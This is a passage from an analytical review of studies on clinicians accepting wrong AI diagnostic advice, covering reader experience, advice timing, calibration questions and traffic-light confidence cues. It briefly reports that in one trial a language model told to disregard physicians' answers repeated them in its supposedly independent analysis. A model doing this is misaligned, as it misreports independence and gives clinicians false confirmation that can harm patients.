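Small groups alone could explain most of the disagreement. The results for the most experienced readers come from five people in the mammography experiment, probably three in the aneurysm study and four or six in the Barrett's study. Harada's finding that interns followed the list more depended on three interns. When the true effect of experience is small, groups of this size will sometimes show a large effect and sometimes none. Researchers may also wrongly conclude that two small groups are alike because a test found no difference. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant interaction between seniority and help from a language model among 42 orthopaedic physicians (P = .10), but warns against taking this as evidence of equal benefit.

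A much larger study suggests that experience matters less. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how AI would affect a given radiologist. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI did not consistently gain more from it, either. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot exercise with second-year medical students, found the largest gains among those who were least accurate without AI, but people who score badly on one set of cases tend to improve on the next even without AI.

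Yu's result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the overall effect of AI combines the effects of right and wrong advice. Imagine software that is right for 80% of patients. A junior radiologist gains 10 points when it is right and loses 30 when it is wrong, while a senior colleague gains 5 and loses 10. Both gain 2 points on average. Experience would then be unrelated to the overall effect, even though wrong advice harmed the junior three times as much. The Barrett's study weakly supports one half of this picture, that experts gain less from correct advice, since its experts corrected fewer of their mistakes after receiving it. The ear infection study contradicts this picture.

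The difference between images and written cases doesn't explain why the results on experience conflict. A trained eye can check an image in seconds, while a chatbot can argue for its suggestion in a written case, but experience didn't consistently help more with images. It seemed to protect readers of mammograms and brain scans, but made no visible difference with the endoscopy videos. Among the written tasks, attending physicians followed Harada's list less than interns did, and trained clinicians resisted the autism program better than trainees. Only the claim about Qazi's trial, which has the least published support, suggests the opposite.

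Familiarity with the software could make clinicians more or less likely to accept wrong suggestions. A physician who has used chatbots for years may have seen them make mistakes, or may have stopped looking for them. Older radiologists may also have used earlier detection software. During the design of the mammography experiment in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a senior radiologist said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with that software and might distrust AI as a result. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* therefore recorded each participant's experience with such tools separately from how recently she had classified mammograms. Most studies don't, so some of the resistance they find in a "very experienced" group may come from distrust of earlier software. That distrust would protect clinicians only until they came to trust the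 new system, and in the meantime it would lead them to reject some correct advice.

Task expertise probably makes clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and even experts can't be relied on to reject all of it. Years in practice are a poor measure of this expertise. A hospital that wants to know which of its doctors are at risk would learn more by testing them on a few dozen relevant cases without AI than by looking up when they qualified.

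### Whether experience changes the effect of format

Nearly all of these studies gave every clinician advice in the same format, so they can't show whether a list or an explanation is safer for specialists than for novices. A specialist may see at once which of five listed diagnoses are implausible, so a long list would do her little harm. But it may also help her less than it helps a novice, because she had already thought of the alternatives.

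Spitzer's comparison of radiologists with more and less than 12 years in the field comes closest to testing the effect of experience across all three formats, but it was small and did not analyze wrong suggestions separately. In Khanna's experiment, adding reasons to wrong advice did the most harm to the students who were most accurate without help. None of those students had any years of practice, so the result applies to unaided accuracy and not to experience.

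Detecting a 15-point difference in acceptance between two formats takes about 170 answers per format. Testing whether that difference is 15 points larger for novices than for specialists takes about 340 answers per format from each group, four times as many in total. If each radiologist saw two wrong suggestions in each format, a proper test would need about 170 specialists and 170 novices. Both groups should also read some cases without advice, so that researchers can compare clinicians by what they know as well as by their titles.

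## When the advice appears and how its confidence is shown

A hospital can choose when its software shows a suggestion and whether to include a confidence rating, and both are quicker to change than its doctors' skill. These choices might help clinicians resist wrong advice, but the recommendations for both are stronger than the evidence supports.

### Diagnosing before or after seeing the advice

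Suppose the radiologist reading the scans of the woman with the eye tumour has to write down her own diagnosis before the software suggests metastatic carcinoma. If she has written melanoma, she would have to abandon an answer she already has reasons for to accept the suggestion, and she can tell from the disagreement that at least one of them is wrong. If she sees the suggestion first, she may search the scans for signs of a cancer that has spread to the eye and never think of melanoma.

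Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the advice has drawbacks too. If she has also settled on metastatic carcinoma, the matching suggestion will make her more confident. If she is wrong and the software is right, she may defend her own answer. Google researchers suspected that the internists who used AMIE did this. Early advice could even help her catch some mistakes, because she can check it against each finding as she reads instead of glancing at it when she thinks she has finished.

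The order can therefore help with correct advice and hurt with wrong advice, or the reverse. Which order gives better accuracy overall depends on how often the software is right:

*Advantage of seeing advice first = r·a − (1 − r)·b*

Compared with diagnosing first, seeing the advice first makes clinicians more accurate when the advice is right and less accurate when it is wrong. The effect on overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the software is right. If, to use invented numbers, seeing the advice first adds 4 percentage points when the advice is right and subtracts 15 when it is wrong, overall accuracy rises by about 1 point with software that is right for 85% of patients and falls by nearly 2 points with software that is right for 70%. The break-even point is 79%. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would show advice first from the software that is right for 85% of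 patients, even though its doctors would then catch fewer of the software's mistakes.

### Order in the skin disease experiment

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned lay people and primary care physicians to diagnose either before or after seeing the AI's advice. They also randomized the kind of explanation. People who diagnosed first answered unaided, then again with the advice on the screen. People who saw the advice first answered with it on the screen, then reconsidered and answered again after the researchers hid it.

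The preprint's abstract states that showing the advice first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. The results for accuracy, which combine right and wrong advice, don't show a disadvantage:

| Accuracy when diagnosing first, compared with seeing advice first | Lay people | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | −5.4 points | −22.6 points |
| Final answers | +0.5 points (−1.7 to 2.6) | −2.0 points (−9.1 to 5.0) |
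| Answers given with the advice on the screen | +0.7 points | +0.2 points |

The top row only reflects that one group had the AI's help and the other did not. The bottom row, calculated from the regression estimates, is closest to practice, because doctors can usually still see the advice when they decide. In that comparison, the order made almost no difference.

The abstract's claim rests instead on the share of participants whom Xu and colleagues call deferential, those who answered incorrectly in every case where the advice was wrong. Among lay people, this share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the advice came first. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, in those given written reasons. Neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment. For the physicians given written reasons, the adjusted difference was 12.1 points (interval −4.4 to 28.6,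 P = .15). Order made almost no difference among physicians who saw only a diagnosis. Written reasons might be especially persuasive to someone who has not yet formed a view, but the difference between these two groups of physicians could also be due to chance (P = .31).

Deference, as defined here, is also a poor measure for these physicians. Most saw two or three images with wrong advice. At their unaided accuracy of 11.5%, a physician who ignored the AI completely would still get all of those images wrong, and so count as deferential, roughly 70% to 80% of the time.

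Xu and colleagues' finding is weak evidence for having clinicians diagnose first, though they call it "clear evidence". The recommendation may still be right, but their tables on order don't separate accuracy with right advice from accuracy with wrong advice, a comparison needed to support the claim. Excess acceptance could be measured for both orders, because the first answers of the physicians who diagnosed without help could supply the unaided rate for everyone.

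### A language model as first or second opinion

Another trial favoured early advice, at least on the decisions that matter most to patients. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a specially instructed version of GPT-4, which ranked five possible diagnoses and suggested seven next steps. It could then compare its analysis with the physician's, point out disagreements and criticize both. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered using conventional resources, pasted their answers into the system and then revised or kept them.

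Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The 3-point difference between the two groups' scores with the AI was not statistically significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). The score covered the final diagnosis, next steps, alternative diagnoses, and the findings for and against them. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

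Some of that lead may come from problems in the other group. Six of its 43 physicians did not always follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the vignette without their own answers. The system also failed to show the comparison of the two analyses in 10% of the group's cases.

A more important limit is that the researchers planted no errors, and the AI scored 87% on its own. When advice is that good, anything that makes physicians follow it more closely will tend to raise their scores. It could also do harm on the cases the model gets wrong, but the researchers don't report those separately. When physicians answered first, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Researchers can't make the same count for physicians who saw the analysis first. The trial therefore supports early advice from a good model,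 but it doesn't contradict the argument that committing to an answer first protects against a bad suggestion.

Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' answers can influence the AI. They compared 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of cases when the physician had pasted in their answers first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. Although instructed to disregard the physician's answers, the model did not reliably do so.

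This undermines the main reason for consulting a machine only after reaching a diagnosis. If a physician types in metastatic carcinoma and the model lists it as well, she may take the agreement as independent confirmation when the model is partly repeating her answer. QMR's lists were not independent of Berner's residents either, but a chatbot that has read the physician's conclusion can repeat it even when she enters all the findings. A seemingly simple remedy is for the software to analyse the case before it receives her answer and hide the result until she has committed to a diagnosis.

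Answering before the AI may also take physicians longer. They averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did. This difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds (P = .016) without the six physicians who had departed from the instructions.

### Asking physicians whether the list contains the answer

Researchers can try to make clinicians judge each piece of advice before they use it, instead of changing the order. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested a very simple version of this, using ten-item lists from the same Japanese system as Harada's earlier experiment. Trust calibration means adjusting one's trust to how reliable the software is. All 20 physicians received the list together with the case, so the experiment did not vary the timing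 of the advice.

Each physician read 20 real patient histories and had three minutes per case to write at most three diagnoses. The list contained the correct diagnosis in ten of the 20 cases. Half of the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

The question did not improve their diagnoses. Physicians who had to answer it were right in 41.5% of cases, and the others in 46.0% (P = .27). The interval for the difference runs from about 13 points worse with the question to about 4 points better, so it leaves little room for a large benefit. Their 200 judgements suggest why:

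| AI's list | Physician thought the diagnosis was on it | Physician thought it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the correct diagnosis | 87 | 13 |
| Lacked the correct diagnosis | 64 | 36 |

The physicians judged 61.5% of the lists correctly, compared with the 50% they would have reached by answering "yes" every time. They answered "yes" about three quarters of the time. When they said the correct diagnosis was missing, they were right in 36 of 49 cases. But they answered "yes" for 64 of the 100 lists that lacked it.

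A physician is unlikely to notice that the correct diagnosis is missing from a list of ten plausible conditions unless she has already thought of it. If she suspects appendicitis, for example, she can look for it in the list, but without a good idea of her own she has nothing to compare the list with. Asking her whether a diagnosis is missing gives her no new information about what it might be.

Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that better calibration could improve diagnosis. Physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had correctly judged whether the list contained the right diagnosis, and 20.8% when they had not. The association remained strong after adjustment for how common and typical the disease was (odds ratio 5.90). But causation probably runs partly the other way, since a physician who knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list.

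The question may not have made physicians warier, either. Afterward, those who had answered it estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, and the others estimated it at 45%. The true figure for these cases was 50%. With ten physicians in each group, the difference could be due to chance (P = .12). Sakamoto and colleagues plan to tell participants the AI's accuracy in advance next time, and to warn them when they trust it too much or too little. They also mention earlier research in which a specific prompt to look for findings that don't fit worked better than general reflection.

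### A traffic light beside the recommendation

In their second trial, Qazi and colleagues gave physicians the kind of outside information that Sakamoto's question lacked. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI use diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, and a rating of each recommendation, averaged from three language models and shown as a number and a traffic light.

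Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = .016). In the team's first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors had lowered a similar score by 14.0 points. The gain from the cues is about half the size of that loss, but the two trials may not be comparable because they used different versions of ChatGPT and the second had no group with error-free advice.

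The trial's registry entry, also from Qazi and colleagues, sets out how the traffic light was to work:

- Red means that the average rating is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange means that the average is above the benchmark accuracy but below 100%.
- Green requires an average of 100%, which is possible only if all three models are completely confident.

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is red. Ratings of 98%, 95% and 92% average 95%, which is below 100%, so a recommendation that all three models rate highly still gets an orange light. Green should therefore be rare, and orange would probably appear on most correct recommendations and on any errors the models miss.

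The abstract reports one difference across all six vignettes, not a separate one for the three with wrong advice. If the whole benefit came from those three, the gain on them was about 15 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 28. If the cues made physicians read everything more carefully, the gain could have been 7.6 points for both right and wrong advice. If red or orange lights also led physicians to reject some correct advice, the gain on wrong advice must have been more than 15 points. These possibilities have different consequences for a hospital, because its software will usually be right far more than half the time.

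The trial also combined the two cues, so it can't show which one worked. The benchmark figure, which is the same for every patient, may even be falsely reassuring, because ChatGPT presumably did much better on the benchmarks than the 50% it was made to score in the trial. The rating of each recommendation more likely caused the improvement, but confirming this would require a third group shown only the benchmark figure.

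### When the rating is wrong

A rating is wrong if it gives an incorrect recommendation an orange or green light, or a correct one a red light. The registry entry lists a planned comparison of the cues' effect across colours, but the abstract does not report the result. So it is unclear whether physicians accept a mistake more readily when it gets an orange or green light than when they see no light.

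Language models have been poor at rating their own answers. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* found that GPT-4o's confidence differed by at most 5.4% between correct and incorrect answers, too little to tell safe advice from dangerous advice. Less accurate models tended to report higher confidence. Newer models may do better, and averaging the ratings of three models should reduce the effect of any one model's misjudgements.

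Averaging helps less when the models share a mistake. According to the registry entry, the three raters were to be Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, one of which also supplied the recommendations. That model may well detect an error planted by researchers, but it is likely to accept an error of its own, and the other two may accept it too. If all three strongly favoured metastatic carcinoma for the woman with the eye tumour, the radiologist would see an orange or even a green light beside the wrong answer. A trial with planted errors could therefore overstate how well the traffic light works on errors the model makes itself.

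The share of wrong advice matters as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the light turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 15% of correct ones. A red light lowers acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 25% and of correct advice from 90% to 80%, while the other colours change nothing. For every 100 recommendations:

| | Half of the advice is wrong, as in the trial | One fifth is wrong |
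|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice with a red light | 35 | 14 |
| Wrong advice without a red light | 15 | 6 |
| Correct advice with a red light | 7.5 | 12 |
| Wrong suggestions newly rejected | 8.75 | 3.5 |
| Correct suggestions newly rejected | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Net improvement | 8.0 | 2.3 |

The same light is more than three times as beneficial in the trial's mix of cases as when the software is right for 80% of patients. At 80% accuracy, nearly half of the red lights are false alarms, and physicians who notice this may start to ignore them. The example also assumes that an orange light doesn't affect whether physicians accept the advice. If they take it to mean that the advice has passed a check, they will accept more of the six wrong recommendations that the light missed, though perhaps more of the correct ones too.
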